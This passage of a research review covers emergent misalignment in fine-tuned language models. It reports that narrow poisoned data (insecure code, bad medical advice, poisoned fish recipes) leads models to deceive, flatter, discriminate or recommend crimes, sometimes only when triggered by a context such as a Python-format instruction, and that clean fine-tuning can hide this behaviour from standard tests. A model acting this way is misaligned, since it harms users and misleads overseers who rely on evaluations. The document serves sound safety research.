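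Some bad examples also have more influence than others. Removing a random fifth of the career advice barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the fifth that Paulo and colleagues estimated to be most influential lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. The percentage of wrong data therefore doesn't fully predict the misalignment rate, even within one dataset.

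The test prompts can affect measured misalignment more than the share of wrong data does. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers were misaligned even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the coding data, 22.3 per cent of answers were misaligned at a share of 20 per cent insecure code, and some were still misaligned at 5 per cent. The threshold was therefore above 90 per cent or below 5 per cent, depending on the prompt. As with backdoors, the clean conversations had little effect on the answers to prompts that looked like code.

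The subject and form of the wrong answers matter too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training on bad medical advice made 21.7 per cent of a Qwen2.5 model's answers misaligned, compared with 13.9 per cent for risky financial advice and 6.4 per cent for dangerous advice on extreme sports, although the sports advice was the most explicitly harmful. Insecure code had almost no effect. Li and colleagues found that the same content caused about half as much misalignment when they presented it as code instead of advice. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues needed so much more insecure code than wrong health advice to cause misalignment.

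Misalignment rates also vary with the scoring method. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different graders and different treatment of borderline scores, and the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, which made 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore not good evidence that factual errors caused the misalignment. Ouyang and colleagues recorded only the most probable answer to each question, which can miss misconduct that a model shows occasionally.

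These experiments test the consistency of the errors less than any other factor. In most of them, a language model was told to write the bad answers, so nearly all the answers could have come from the same careless or malicious adviser. Accidental mistakes by many different people would have less in common, so a persona feature would fit them less well, and it could take a much larger share of them to change the model's wider conduct. None of the experiments described here compares the two kinds of error at the same share of the training data.

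### Larger models and early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned separate versions of 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each, and had them complete 240 neutral sentence openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version's completions scored significantly worse than the secure version's. This comparison removes changes that any fine-tuning on code would cause.

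Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion, showed the effect with both seeds. Three other models showed it with one seed. Across these models and GPT-4o, the correlation between the effect and model size was 0.67, mainly because of the models with more than 200 billion parameters.

A newer replication found no clear relationship with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

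change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if deception rises from 20 to 60 per cent of answers, the change is 0.5. The average change across all datasets and kinds of conduct was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.217 for Gemma-3-4B. The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, so the results do not rule out a stronger effect in much larger ones.

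The two newest models changed least, with averages of 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They may be more resistant, but Qwen3.8 may also have hardly changed because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that early stopping often prevents misalignment. They saved versions of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, that version had already acquired at least 90 per cent of the skill, and the average across all seven was 93 per cent. OpenAI does not give outsiders access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut its learning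 rate to 3 per cent of the default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the skill.

Early stopping protects a model from random wrong labels because networks learn patterns before exceptions. When a model is trained on insecure code, the wrong answers are the pattern, so a model stopped early has already learned to write insecure code. Early stopping can still limit the damage to that task, but only if there is a gap between learning the task and generalising from it. With bad medical advice, there was almost no gap. All 12 models trained on such advice became misaligned, and no version avoided this while keeping 90 per cent of the skill.

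### Do the models acquire bad values?

A little fine-tuning on correct data can largely reverse misalignment, even when that data is unrelated to the data that caused it. This suggests that the earlier fine-tuning did not replace the model's values. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers in batches of four. After 35 steps, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned if the new data was secure code, and 0.5 per cent if it was correct health advice. They report that 200 examples fully suppressed the misalignment. In a broader test, however, some other kinds of bad conduct had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

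Other experiments suggest this recovery is less complete than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a misaligned Qwen model recover after 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they made the lengths similar. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation, it passed the usual tests. With the Python instruction, however, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times its rate without the instruction.

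A model can also learn to behave differently in different settings. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Fish recipes made up 20 per cent of the set, and only these contained poison. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was on a fishing trip. The recipes had nothing to do with boredom, so the model had generalised beyond cooking, but only in contexts related to fish.

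Even the overall rate of misalignment is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions most studies use. In 68 per cent of the pairs, at least one kind of conduct differed by more than 0.20 on their scale, most often deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of zero across the models on the eight questions, but it increased discrimination.

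These results count against the strongest form of the averaging claim, since a model can learn a general tendency that no single training example states, and correct data elsewhere may only hide it. They are weaker evidence about whether models form lasting goals, because most of the tests grade single answers to short questions. A model that recommends robbing a bank in one conversation does not necessarily pursue a goal across many conversations. Correct data can also generalise. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a few correct answers about health improved a model's conduct on subjects those answers did not cover.
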